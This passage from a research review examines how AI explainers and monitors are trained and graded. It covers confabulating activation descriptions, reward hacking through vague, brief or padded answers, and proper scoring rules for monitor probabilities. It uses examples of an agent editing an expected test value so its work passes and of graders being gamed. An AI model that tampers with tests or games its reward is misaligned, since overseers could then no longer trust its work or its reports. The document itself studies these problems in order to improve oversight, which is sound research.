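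They therefore recommend reading NLA descriptions for their themes, and trusting a specific claim more when it recurs in descriptions of neighbouring words. This is sensible advice for readers but would make a poor grading rule, because claims about themes rule out less. Suppose that 1 text in 20 has a certain theme and 1 in 1,000 contains a certain detail. A theme claim that is right 64% of the time makes that theme about 13 times as likely as it was before, while a detail claim that is right 24% of the time makes the detail 240 times as likely. The details are therefore useful, but NLA descriptions include them without any indication that about three in four are wrong.

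Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that reconstruction did not remove the false claims, whose rate stayed roughly flat throughout training. When the team deleted single claims from descriptions, losing a true claim usually hurt reconstruction more than losing a false one, but the difference was noisy.

Dingeto (2026) offers a reason in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*. He took 1,517 specific claims from the descriptions of a released NLA and replaced them, one at a time, with false alternatives. Reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. This figure is a lower bound, because the method also missed many facts that the activation did contain. But reconstruction survived paraphrasing and collapsed when he masked the content words, which suggests that it depends much more on a text's general subject than on particular facts. A description with the right subject can therefore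 earn a good reward even if its details are wrong.

Dingeto also found that simple classifiers recovered specific facts from the activations about a third as accurately as they recovered the general subject. So many of the details the NLA got wrong were probably not in the activations. No reward could make the verbalizer report missing details reliably, and a good explainer would leave them out or give them a low probability.

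Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained NLAs on three open models and found that the descriptions became both more informative and less reliable. They used separate judges for the two qualities. To measure information, they paired similar texts that give different answers to a question. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" give different answers to "Who lent the book?" A judge that saw only the NLA's description had to choose an answer. They measured how much more probability the judge gave to the correct answer when it saw the right description instead of the other text's description. A description that mentions only the lending of a book does not raise this probability.

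At the start of training, the right description made the correct answer about two to three times as probable as the wrong description did. Within a few hundred updates, the ratio rose to between three and eleven, depending on the model. An index combining unsupported claims and writing defects also rose with reconstruction quality during training, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 in the three models. Training longer on the same reward therefore won't fix the problem, though these correlations don't establish that better reconstruction causes more invention, since any two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated. In four NLAs released by Anthropic, between 76% and 93% of the assertions that the judge assessed were unsupported or contradicted. Yet a judge reading only the descriptions could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of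 the time.

Lek and colleagues then changed the reward. In their version, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. A description earns credit for excluding activations that the noisy copy alone would leave possible, even if it doesn't improve the single best guess of the activation. This reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted assertions from 77.8% to 60.8% for Gemma-3-12B, and by about 12 and 9 percentage points for the other two models.

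Vaguer descriptions would also have produced fewer false assertions, and the study did not measure vagueness directly. But a judge using the Flow-NLA descriptions to classify the Gemma texts was right 83.8% of the time, compared with 84.2% for the ordinary NLA, and accuracy rose slightly for the other two models. The descriptions had therefore kept most of their content. They were still not trustworthy, because more than 60% of their assertions failed the check in every model.

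### Penalising false claims throughout training

A more obvious correction is to penalise false claims directly. Bazzani and Mossing did this throughout an NLA's training and got vague, hedged descriptions. The number of false claims fell, but they attributed this to the vaguer wording rather than to more informative descriptions.

One of their examples is an announcement of a Korean language event that offers Cornell gift cards as a prize and honours students who have completed three years of Korean courses. An ordinary NLA described it as "promoting Korean language club at Loyola Chicago" and also mentioned UC Berkeley, though the printed passage names neither university. The NLA trained with the penalty wrote "Korean language or cultural participation, likely university setting".

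The description from the penalised NLA is more accurate than the other, which could mislead a reader into looking for a club in Chicago, but it is more accurate largely because its claims are broader. Its opening sentence uses "or" three times: "an event or a presentation", "language or culture", and "students or a programme". Each alternative makes the claim safer but less informative, like the guess "Yale or Harvard", and the word "likely" adds a hedge without giving a probability. Neither description mentions the prize or the three-year courses, which an explainer could have reported truthfully if the activation contained them.

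The accuracy rates from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues help explain this outcome. Suppose a judge gives +1 for a true claim and −1 for a false one. A detail that is right 24% of the time has an expected score of 0.24 − 0.76 = −0.52, while a theme that is right 64% of the time has an expected score of +0.28. The verbalizer can therefore raise its reward by replacing details with themes. It loses little by doing so if, as Dingeto found, reconstruction hardly depends on individual details. The rates come from a different and much larger model, so the exact numbers would differ for Qwen3-8B, but the incentive is the same whenever details are wrong more often than right.

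### A short phase with a different rubric

In the short final phase that Bazzani and Mossing used instead, they trained three NLAs for 50 more rounds with a Claude Opus 4.8 judge. The judge saw the text up to the point where they had recorded the activation, four sampled continuations of it, and eight descriptions in shuffled order. It gave each description a score *s* from 1 to 9, which added

0.0213 × (*s* − 5)/4

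to the reconstruction reward. A score of 9 therefore added 0.0213 and a score of 1 subtracted the same amount. The number looks tiny, but they chose it so that the judge would account for about half of the variation in the total reward. They also increased its weight gradually over the first 25 rounds, so the judge had its full influence for only the last 25.

The judge's instructions give high credit to specific, correct claims, heavily penalize incorrect ones, and neither reward nor penalize claims the judge can't check. Statements that are true but empty, such as "this is a text about a topic", earn almost nothing. Under a rubric like this, a monitor would gain very little from writing "Some actions may warrant attention".

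The rubric still favours leaving out uncertain details. If a wrong detail loses twice as many points as a correct one gains, the verbalizer should include a detail only when it has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. Most details in an ordinary NLA description would fail that test. The instructions also rank a short explanation with no errors above a rich one with some. They are slightly inconsistent about claims that the judge can't check. Such claims supposedly carry no penalty, but a description can get the lowest score if they make up most of it.

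After the 50 rounds, the NLAs' checkable claims were substantially more accurate. A separate vagueness score, also assigned by Claude Opus 4.8, rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. Vaguer wording could still explain some of the improvement, because accuracy is the share of checkable claims that are correct. But most of the other tests showed no meaningful decline. In several of them, a judge tries to recover a specific fact from the descriptions, such as a secret word or the period when a book was written, and would have done worse if the descriptions had lost much of their content.

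The exception was a test in which Bazzani and Mossing add a concept to Qwen's activations while it processes an unrelated text, then check whether the concept appears in the NLA's description. It appeared less often after the final phase. This may be because the judge compares claims with the text and its likely continuations, where an added concept wouldn't appear. The rubric gives no credit for claims about the model's inner state, even true ones. An auditor may care most about these claims, for example when Claude Opus 4.8 appeared to reason about a grader that nobody had mentioned.

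A reward for specific and correct claims about a text can also encourage copying. One experimental NLA, which received activations from 12 consecutive positions, reproduced an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the source even without a factual reward. The ordinary version reproduced an average of 2.8. A verbatim quotation would score very well under the rubric, but an auditor who already has the transcript would learn nothing from it.

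All of these experiments used a single model with 8 billion parameters. The vagueness score is also hard to interpret, since Bazzani and Mossing don't give its scale, and Claude Opus 4.8 supplied both the score and the reward. If it misses some kinds of empty wording, it would have missed them both when supplying the reward and when scoring vagueness. Bauer and colleagues warn that model judges are noisy on open-ended answers and that measuring vagueness reliably takes careful prompts and some checking by hand.

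It is also unclear why the final phase avoided most of the vagueness. The verbalizer trained on the factual reward for far less time, and it had already learned to write informative descriptions when the phase began. The rubric's credit for specific claims may also have helped, but Bazzani and Mossing describe that rubric only for the final phase, so their comparison can't separate its effect from that of the shorter training. Using the same rubric for all 500 rounds would show whether rewarding specific claims prevents the drift or only slows it.

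## Hedging and safe statements in AI reviews and long answers

An NLA penalized for false claims throughout training became vague, but the same penalty might affect other systems differently, since describing activations is an unusual task. AI reviews of scientific papers show how specific AI reviewers are without training on such a penalty, and long factual answers show what happens when developers train for accuracy.

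### False claims in AI reviews

In *Sem-Detect*, Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026) built a program that distinguishes AI-written peer reviews from human ones. They thought false claims might help identify the AI reviews, so they used a language model to check each claim in the reviews of 30 papers against the paper itself. The papers came from ICLR 2021, a machine learning conference. Human reviews contained an average of 0.32 false claims each, while the averages for AI models ranged from 0.03 for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 0.17 for Qwen3-235B.

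In the full set of ICLR 2021 reviews, AI reviews made about 32 claims each and human reviews about 23, so brevity doesn't explain why the AI reviews were safer. If the 30 papers were typical, about 1.4% of the human claims were false, compared with 0.1% to 0.5% of the AI claims.

Duarte and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers are more cautious and engage with papers more superficially, so they make fewer specific claims that could be wrong. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it. Before checking the claims, they discarded about a quarter of them, such as "the document is well-written", because they couldn't be checked against the paper. Comparing the shares discarded from AI and human reviews would have tested the explanation fairly directly, but they report only the overall share. The checking model also counted only outright inventions, such as a dataset that the paper never used,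 and passed anything that could have come from misreading or poor reasoning. The sample is also small. At about four human reviews per paper, the human rate amounts to fewer than 40 false claims in total.

One of the AI reviews they reprint contains both kinds of criticism. The first is that the paper doesn't compare its method with SAC or PPO, two standard algorithms, and anyone can check this. The second is that the paper "acknowledges scalability concerns but does not thoroughly address them". This criticism would fit many papers, and the word "thoroughly" makes it hard to refute.

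AI reviews of the same paper were also more similar to each other than to human reviews. AI reviewers may fall back on stock criticisms, or they may all notice the same real faults. Comparing AI reviews of different papers would help separate these explanations, because stock criticisms should appear in reviews of many papers.

### How specific AI reviews are

Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, measured specificity directly. They had three models review 50 submissions to ICLR 2026 and 31 papers from the journal *Nature Communications*, then applied GranuScore, which measures how abstract a text is. A lower score means finer detail. For ICLR, they also compared each reviewer's ratings for papers the conference later accepted with those for papers it rejected.

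| Reviewer | GranuScore, ICLR | GranuScore, *Nature Communications* | Words per ICLR review | Mean rating, accepted / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.7 | 61.5 | 3,447 | 7.29 / 6.41 |
| Human | 68.4 | 65.5 | 454 | 5.18 / 3.65 |
| Qwen3-VL | 70.0 | 67.9 | 2,579 | 7.95 / 7.86 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 70.1 | 73.0 | 1,893 | 8.00 / 8.03 |

GPT-5 wrote more specific reviews than the human reviewers at both venues, while the two open models wrote more abstract ones. At ICLR, the open models differed from humans by only about a third of the standard deviation of the human scores. So AI reviewers as a group don't seem to be vague, though some models are. But GranuScore measures only wording, so an invented detail would presumably improve the score as much as an observed one.

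Giving every paper a similar rating is another way of playing safe. Llama gave nearly every paper an 8, whether or not the conference later accepted it, so its ratings were of no use to an editor. Its text also praised nearly every paper. Phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" appeared in 47 of its 50 ICLR reviews, compared with 44 of 192 human reviews.

GPT-5 also raised far more concerns, with a median of 36 per review against 11 for humans. At ICLR, its reviews covered 52% of the weaknesses that the human reviewers together had raised, while a single human review covered 27% of those raised by the other human reviewers. When Fichtl and colleagues limited each reviewer to the number of concerns an average human raises, GPT-5 did about as well as a human, so most of its advantage came from raising more concerns.

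Grading reviews on overall quality might do little to make them less vague. When GPT-5 graded the ICLR reviews out of 7, it gave Qwen's reviews an average of 5.8 and Llama's 3.5, although both sets were equally abstract. Human reviews also got 3.5, despite being slightly more specific than Qwen's. GPT-5 gave its own reviews 6.7, which may partly reflect a preference for its own style.

### The AAAI-26 pilot

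The largest deployment of AI reviewers so far was at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. The system examined each paper in five stages. It could run code in the stage on correctness and search the literature in the stage on significance. It then drafted a review, checked the draft for unsubstantiated claims and missing details, and revised it.

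Authors and committee members submitted 5,834 survey responses, rating their agreement with statements about a review from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors. In written comments, respondents most often praised the AI reviews for turning criticisms into revisions that authors could act on. But respondents also thought AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues (by 0.38 points) and to contain technical errors of their own (by 0.22 points).

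The last result runs in the opposite direction to the false-claim counts in *Sem-Detect*. The AAAI system may have made more specific claims and therefore been wrong more often. The two studies can't establish that, because they used different systems and the survey recorded volunteers' impressions of errors rather than counting them. The survey didn't measure specificity either, though reviews that people criticise for nitpicking are probably specific.

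Biswas and colleagues also planted errors in published papers, producing 783 altered versions, and gave the system credit only if its review explicitly identified the planted error, not for a vague remark about the right part of the paper. The underlying model caught 42.9% of the errors with a single prompt, and the full system caught 63.9%. The stage that assesses a paper's significance caught 53.2% of the errors about significance, but the final review identified only 44.8% of them, so the system had evidently dropped some specific findings by the time it wrote the review.

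This test doesn't penalise false criticisms, so a reviewer could improve its result by complaining about everything. In 2024, OpenAI found that longer critiques from CriticGPT, an early model trained to find bugs in code, caught more bugs but also raised more false alarms. However, a developer who counts only false alarms will push a reviewer towards saying little.

*Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes shallow reviews as a common failure in AI peer review, and generic, overly positive feedback as a limitation of models that are only prompted, not trained, to review. The survey covers several remedies. Remor, for example, trains a reviewer with a combined reward for criticism, relevance and actionable suggestions, and other methods reward reviewers for comments that help authors improve the work. Training on an accuracy grade for reviews can't explain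 the shallow reviews from prompted models, since they never had that training. They may write shallow reviews because it is much easier to write a generic criticism than to find a real fault.

### Vague, brief and padded answers

Training for factuality is a closer test of the incentive. The usual grading program splits a long answer into small claims and checks each against web search results or a reference text. Precision is the share of claims that the evidence supports. A model can raise its precision by knowing more, but also by giving vague, brief or padded answers.

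Suppose a monitor has to report on the session in which the agent changed the expected value in `test_total.py`. It could write a vague report that some actions may warrant attention, a brief report that the agent ran the tests, or a padded report listing thirty commands that the agent ran. All three could score 100% for precision without mentioning the changed value.

Brief, padded and vague reports each need a different check. Counting claims will expose a brief report, and checking whether each claim is relevant will expose a padded one. A test for falsifiability alone would miss padding, which can be full of precise, falsifiable claims. Those claims have little value in Dorst and Mandelkern's formula for guesses because they rule out none of the possible answers to the question asked. Exposing a vague report requires an estimate of how much its claims rule out, which the factuality studies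 don't include. Some of their grading programs extract only checkable claims, so they may not count a vague sentence. A fall in the number of claims may therefore mean that the model wrote less or that it wrote more vaguely.

### Training that made answers brief

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a long answer 1 point if every claim was supported and 0 otherwise. It subtracted up to 0.2 points for giving little information and up to 0.2 for formatting errors.

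This reward strongly favours short answers. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, a 5-claim answer earns the point with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, and a 20-claim answer with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. Even if the short answer loses the full 0.2 for lack of information and the long one loses nothing, the short answer's expected score is higher (0.57 against 0.36).

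The models did give shorter answers after training. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B before and after training with Wang and colleagues' preferred version of the method. The number of correct claims per answer is the number of claims multiplied by the share that were correct.

| Test | Claims per answer | Correct claims per answer | Answers with no false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (FActScore) | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 | 5.0% → 44.2% |
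| Open questions (LongFact) | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 | 38.0% → 73.0% |
| Questions about a supplied document (FACTS Grounding) | 8.5 → 4.2 | 7.1 → 3.9 | 47.1% → 79.4% |

Shorter answers were an improvement for biographies, where most of the original model's claims were made up. The trained model made fewer than half as many claims but a larger number of correct ones. On the other two tests, most of the original claims were correct, and on LongFact the trained model made 6.0 fewer correct claims and 1.9 fewer incorrect ones per answer. The trained model also refused about 30% of the biography questions, and the biography figures count these refusals as answers with no false claims.

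Wang and colleagues regarded the too-short answers as reward hacking and tried two other ways to discourage them. In one, a judge compared each answer with the original model's and rewarded the more informative one. This hardly changed the number of claims, apparently because the original answers contained so many errors that the judge kept preferring the shorter ones. In the other, they rewarded the number of claims relative to the original answer. The answers became longer but were less accurate than under any other version they tried.

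In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (October 2026) tried to reproduce five published training methods and found more extreme cases. KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. This amounts to a confidence target of 2/3, below which the model does better to decline. Amatya and colleagues gave 500 hard factual questions to the model released by KnowRL's developers. Training had raised the share of questions it declined from 10.2% to 93.0%, and its accuracy on the rest from 2.0% to 5.7%. Declining was usually sensible, since the original model had got about 440 answers wrong. But the number of correct answers fell from nine to two, so the higher accuracy rests on two correct answers out of 35.

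Another method, FAITH, cut the average biography from 274 words to 3. It had the highest precision of all the methods on biographies, at 37.4%, even though its responses averaged only 0.4 supported claims. The answers had already shrunk before reinforcement learning began, when the model learned to imitate short reference answers, so the reward wasn't the main cause.

### Training that made answers padded

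Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, saw brevity in one stage of training and padding in the next. They sampled ten answers to each question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and trained the model to imitate the most precise one. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer. They then used reinforcement learning with the reward

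*F*/(*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *F*) + *μW*,

where *T* is the number of claims in the answer and *F* the number that are supported. *W* is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards precision, the second detail and the third relevance and general quality. Setting *λ* or *μ* to zero switches off the second or third term.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
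|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (*λ* = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (*μ* = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (*λ* = 0.01, *μ* = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (*λ* = 0.1, *μ* = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The win rate is how often a separate judge, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's. With the precision reward alone, precision rose by 24.7 points and the answers contained more supported claims, but the judge preferred them only 43.5% of the time. Adding a reward for detail again improved precision and the number of supported claims, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. Chen and colleagues found that the model was adding general statements that were true but less relevant to the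 question. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

The extra 1 in *F*/(*T* + 1) may help explain why this reward led to padding while Wang's led to brevity. Chen and colleagues added it to avoid dividing by zero, but as Amatya and colleagues point out, it also favours longer answers of equal precision. A fully correct answer with one claim earns 0.5, one with 9 claims earns 0.9 and one with 49 claims earns 0.98. Under Wang's all-or-nothing reward, each additional claim can lose the point but cannot add to it. Although both rewards are meant to encourage accuracy, a model that has run out of relevant facts has a reason to keep adding claims under Chen's reward and to stop under Wang's.

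Adding the relevance term to the precision reward fixed most of the problem. It raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% and lowered precision by only 1.6 points. But giving detail ten times as much weight brought the win rate back below 50%, so the relevance term works only if the reward for detail stays small. The results include one figure for each mix of rewards and no spread across repeated runs, so the smaller differences are hard to interpret.

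Amatya and colleagues looked for the same padding in their reproductions, which all started from the model Chen had used. Among the methods that still produced long answers, 36% to 46% of the biographies contained at least one true but irrelevant claim. Chen's reward also rose with the number of such claims in a biography.

It is less clear that training caused this padding. Discarding irrelevant claims lowered the untrained model's precision on biographies from 35.1% to 28.3%, and that of the model trained with Chen's reward from 34.2% to 30.1%. On a second set of questions, the trained model's precision fell slightly more than the untrained model's. The padding may therefore have been there before training. The measured share of padded answers is probably too high, because two human annotators agreed with only 55% of the filter's decisions to remove a claim. The reproduction of Chen's method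 ran for about a tenth of the original training, so it is weak evidence of what the full training would do.

### Graders that dislike uncertainty

Model graders may also discourage hedging. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers without changing their content. Each grader was also given a reference answer and only had to judge whether the two agreed. Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of one set of correct answers in their plain form, but 47.8% when they included expressions of doubt. For the larger Llama-3-70B, acceptance fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%. Expressions of confidence also lowered acceptance, but by less. Human graders judged the content and were not swayed by the phrases.

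The graders also rejected more wrong answers when the answers sounded doubtful. Llama-3-8B correctly rejected 46.8% of the wrong answers when they were stated plainly and 87.2% when doubt was added. It seems to have treated doubt as evidence that an answer was wrong, even though it had the reference answer. That could be reasonable when nobody can check the answer. When the graders compared two models' answers, adding expressions of doubt to the stronger model's answers switched their preference to the weaker model in over 30% of cases.

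These graders are now old, and the more capable ones were already less sensitive, so the size of the effect probably doesn't apply to current graders. But the bias appeared again in 2025 in simulated job interviews, where language models rated candidates who hedged lower than candidates who gave equivalent answers confidently.

A grader biased against doubtful wording might mark down an overseer for writing "The agent probably changed the expected value", but this bias gives it no reason to mark down "Several aspects of this session deserve attention". Training the overseer on these grades could therefore remove the hedges and leave the vagueness. The bias can't be relied on to remove hedges either, since the NLA in Bazzani and Mossing's experiments became hedged as well as vague despite the factual judge. The 2024 tests used phrases rather than numbers, so they don't show how a grader would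 treat "70%".

Models might also hedge more when a prompt looks like an exam, if they have learned that exams punish mistakes. The direct evidence for this is very weak, because the tests have been too small to show whether the effect exists. The evidence about explicit instructions is firmer. Wang and colleagues trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When they tested the model without that instruction, its accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. The model had learned to admit ignorance only when told to, and an overseer trained in the same way might depend on its prompt just as much.

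## How proper scoring rules reward an honest probability

An overseer can state its doubt as a number, as in report C, which gives a 70% chance that the agent changed the expected value in `test_total.py`. The grader needs a formula that turns the 70% and the outcome into a score, and the formula should give the overseer no reason to write 50% to be safe or 100% to sound sure. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described the same problem in weather forecasting. He warned that a forecaster might start "hedging" or "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to analyse the weather.

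### What makes a scoring rule proper

One natural formula pays a forecaster the probability that she gave to whatever happened. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, shows why this formula fails to reward honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that tomorrow has a 70% chance of being sunny, 20% of being cloudy and 10% of being rainy. If she reports these probabilities, her expected payment is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54. If she instead reports that sunshine is certain, her expected payment is 0.7. Training a monitor on this formula would push it to report a 70% suspicion as a certainty.

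A scoring rule for probabilities depends only on the reported probabilities and on what happened. It is proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives an example that is proper but not strictly proper. The rule awards 1 point if the outcome that the forecaster rated most likely occurs, and 0 otherwise. A monitor that is 70% confident has an expected score of 0.7 whether it reports 51%, 70% or 100%, so it has no incentive to lie or to work out the exact probability. Both definitions assume that the overseer has no stake in the report beyond the score.

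### The Brier score and the log score

For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Brier's original version adds the squared differences for both outcomes, such as "rain" and "no rain", so its scores are twice as large as the ones used today.

The proof that this score is strictly proper takes one line of algebra. Let *p* be the monitor's honest probability and *x* the probability it states. With probability *p* the event happens and the score is (1 − *x*)²; otherwise the score is *x*². The expected score is therefore

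*p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*x* − *p*)².

Both sides multiply out to *x*² − 2*px* + *p*. The monitor can't change *p*(1 − *p*), which depends only on what it believes. The other term, (*x* − *p*)², is zero if the monitor states its honest probability and positive otherwise.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the monitor gave to what happened, so higher is better. It is also strictly proper. The formula that rewarded lying about the sunshine is similar, but taking the logarithm removes that reward. This table shows both scores for a monitor whose honest probability is 70%.

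| Stated probability | Brier score if the event happened | Brier score if it did not | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | −0.76 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | −∞ |

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a monitor that hedges by reporting 50% worsens its expected Brier score by 0.04 compared with reporting 70%. Exaggerating to 90% worsens the score by the same amount, and claiming certainty worsens it by 0.09. Under the log score, reporting 90% is noticeably worse than reporting 50%, and the expected penalty grows without limit as the report approaches 100%, because the event still has a 30% chance of not happening.

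Brier thought that a little experience with his score would convince forecasters they could not beat it by writing only zeros and ones. He also pointed out that a forecaster with no skill does best by stating the base rate every time. In his example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. A constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21 in today's form of the score, while the actual forecasts, which varied, scored about 0.095. Training a language model on such a score gives it an incentive to state honest probabilities, but whether it learns to do so is an empirical question.

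### The curve behind every proper rule

Many other scoring rules are strictly proper, and they all give the same shape when an honest forecaster's expected score is plotted against the honest probability *p*. Higher scores have to be better in this plot, so the Brier score takes a minus sign. Its plot is then the U-shaped curve −*p*(1 − *p*), with a height of 0 at both ends and −0.25 in the middle.

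If the monitor states 70%, the straight line that touches the curve at 0.7 gives its two possible scores. The line's height at the right-hand edge, where the probability is 1, is −0.09, the monitor's score if the event happened. Its height at the left-hand edge is −0.49, the score if the event did not happen. These are the table's figures with the sign reversed.

The same picture shows how much misreporting lowers the expected score. If the monitor's honest probability is 70% but it reports 50%, its expected score is the height, at 0.7, of the line that touches the curve at 0.5. That line is flat at −0.25, and the curve at 0.7 is at −0.21, so the monitor loses 0.04. Because the curve bends upwards everywhere, a line that touches it at one point lies below it at all others, so every misreport lowers the expected score.

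Mathematicians call this gap a Bregman divergence. For the Brier score, it is the squared difference between the honest and the stated probability. For the log score, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Neyman notes that the gap also measures how much a piece of evidence improves the monitor's expected score. If evidence moves the monitor from 50% to 70%, it should expect its Brier score to be 0.04 better than if it had stayed at 50%.

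Subject to some technical conditions, any curve that bends upwards throughout gives a strictly proper rule, and every strictly proper rule comes from such a curve. The computer scientist John McCarthy stated this in 1956 for events with a finite number of outcomes. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that a colleague named Gleason had found an error affecting the case of two possible outcomes, though McCarthy never understood exactly what was at issue. The result held up, and Leonard Savage developed it in 1971 as part of a theory of subjective probability. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), Gneiting and Raftery later extended it to outcomes of any kind.

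### Which mistakes each rule punishes

The confidence targets of Kalai and colleagues turn out to be building blocks for these rules. Suppose a grader uses the version that pays 1 − *t* for a correct claim, −*t* for a false one and 0 for silence, applies it at every target *t* from 0 to 1, and averages the results. The monitor states a single number *x*, and the grader treats it as having made the claim at every target below *x*. If the event happened, the average is *x* − *x*²/2, and if it did not, the average is −*x*²/2. In both cases this equals

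(*y* − *B*)/2,

where *y* is the outcome (1 or 0) and *B* is the Brier score. The monitor can't affect *y*, so maximising this average is the same as minimising the Brier score.

Gneiting and Raftery give Mark Schervish's general theorem that a proper rule for a yes-or-no event amounts to a weighted collection of such targets. The Brier score weights them all equally, while the log score gives the target *t* a weight of 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)). Under the log score, a target of 1% therefore counts about 25 times as much as a target of 50%.

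This matters for monitors because serious misconduct is rare. If a monitor knows only the base rate of severe overselling, 1.8% in Zhang's public sessions, its honest probability is 1.8%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.0177. If it writes 0.1% instead, its expected score is 0.0180, less than 2% worse. The expected log score goes from −0.090 to −0.125, almost 40% worse. The Brier score therefore barely penalizes a monitor for all but ruling out rare misconduct. Neyman suggests using the log score if the difference between low and extremely low probabilities matters. But the log score gives an infinite penalty for a single 0% on a session that turns out to be bad, so a grader would have to forbid 0% and 100% to keep the average usable.

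The targets also correspond to decisions that readers make. One reader might stop the agent at a 30% chance of tampering, while another would wait for 90%, and both can use the same stated probability. Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating* that any such decision generates its own proper scoring rule, and that the penalty for poor calibration under that rule equals what the reader loses, over a series of cases, by acting on the probabilities as stated.

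### How the Brier score combines calibration and sharpness

Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts and found that when forecasters gave a probability of 80% or more, it rained only half the time, so they were badly calibrated at that end of the scale. He added that even a good match between forecasts and frequencies would not show how useful the forecasts were, because the most useful ones are near 0% or 100%. His score accounts for both calibration and closeness to these extremes, and it separates into one part for each.

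Suppose 20 of 100 agent sessions contain misconduct, and a monitor gives each session a probability. Put the sessions with the same stated probability into one group. In group *k*, let *x*ₖ be the stated probability, *r*ₖ the share of sessions that are actually bad, and *w*ₖ the group's share of all sessions. Applying the algebra of the proof to each group, with *r*ₖ in place of *p*, gives

Brier score = Σ *w*ₖ(*x*ₖ − *r*ₖ)² + Σ *w*ₖ*r*ₖ(1 − *r*ₖ).

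The first sum is the calibration error, which is zero if every stated probability matches the frequency in its group. The second sum measures how mixed the groups are. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) describes forecasting as sorting cases into groups and then labelling each group with a probability. The second sum depends only on the sorting, so changing the labels affects only the first.

The next table compares four monitors on the 100 sessions.

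| What the monitor states | Calibration error | Mixing within groups | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for every session | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 | −0.50 |
| 64% for 25 sessions (16 bad), 5.3% for 75 (4 bad) | 0 | 0.095 | 0.095 | −0.32 |
| 100% for the same 25 sessions, 0% for the same 75 | 0.035 | 0.095 | 0.130 | −∞ |
| 50% for 40 sessions (20 bad), 0% for 60 (none bad) | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | −0.28 |

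The monitor that always assigns 20% is perfectly calibrated but has no sharpness. The monitor that assigns either 64% or 5.3% is equally well calibrated, but its probabilities show a reader which cases to check, and its Brier score is better by 0.065. That difference equals the average squared distance of its probabilities from the 20% base rate, so the Brier score directly rewards a calibrated monitor for sharpness.

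Flat verdicts of 100% and 0% are wrong in 13 of the 100 sessions and score 0.13. This is worse than giving honest probabilities for the same groups but better than saying 20% every time, even though the flat verdicts are the only badly calibrated statements in the table. A grader that tested only calibration would therefore wrongly rank the monitor that always says 20% above the one that gives flat verdicts. Calibration also requires no expertise. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster with no knowledge of meteorology can follow a procedure that guarantees calibrated forecasts whatever the weather does.

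Miscalibrated probabilities are much easier to correct than forecasts that fail to separate likely events from unlikely ones. If events forecast at 100% have happened 64% of the time, a reader can treat "100%" as 64%. Foster and Hart prove that this works while the forecasts are still coming in. Replacing each forecast with the frequency observed after earlier identical forecasts eventually improves the Brier score by at least the calibration error, even if the pattern of events keeps changing. No such correction can help the monitor that says 20% every time, because its forecasts don't distinguish one session from another.

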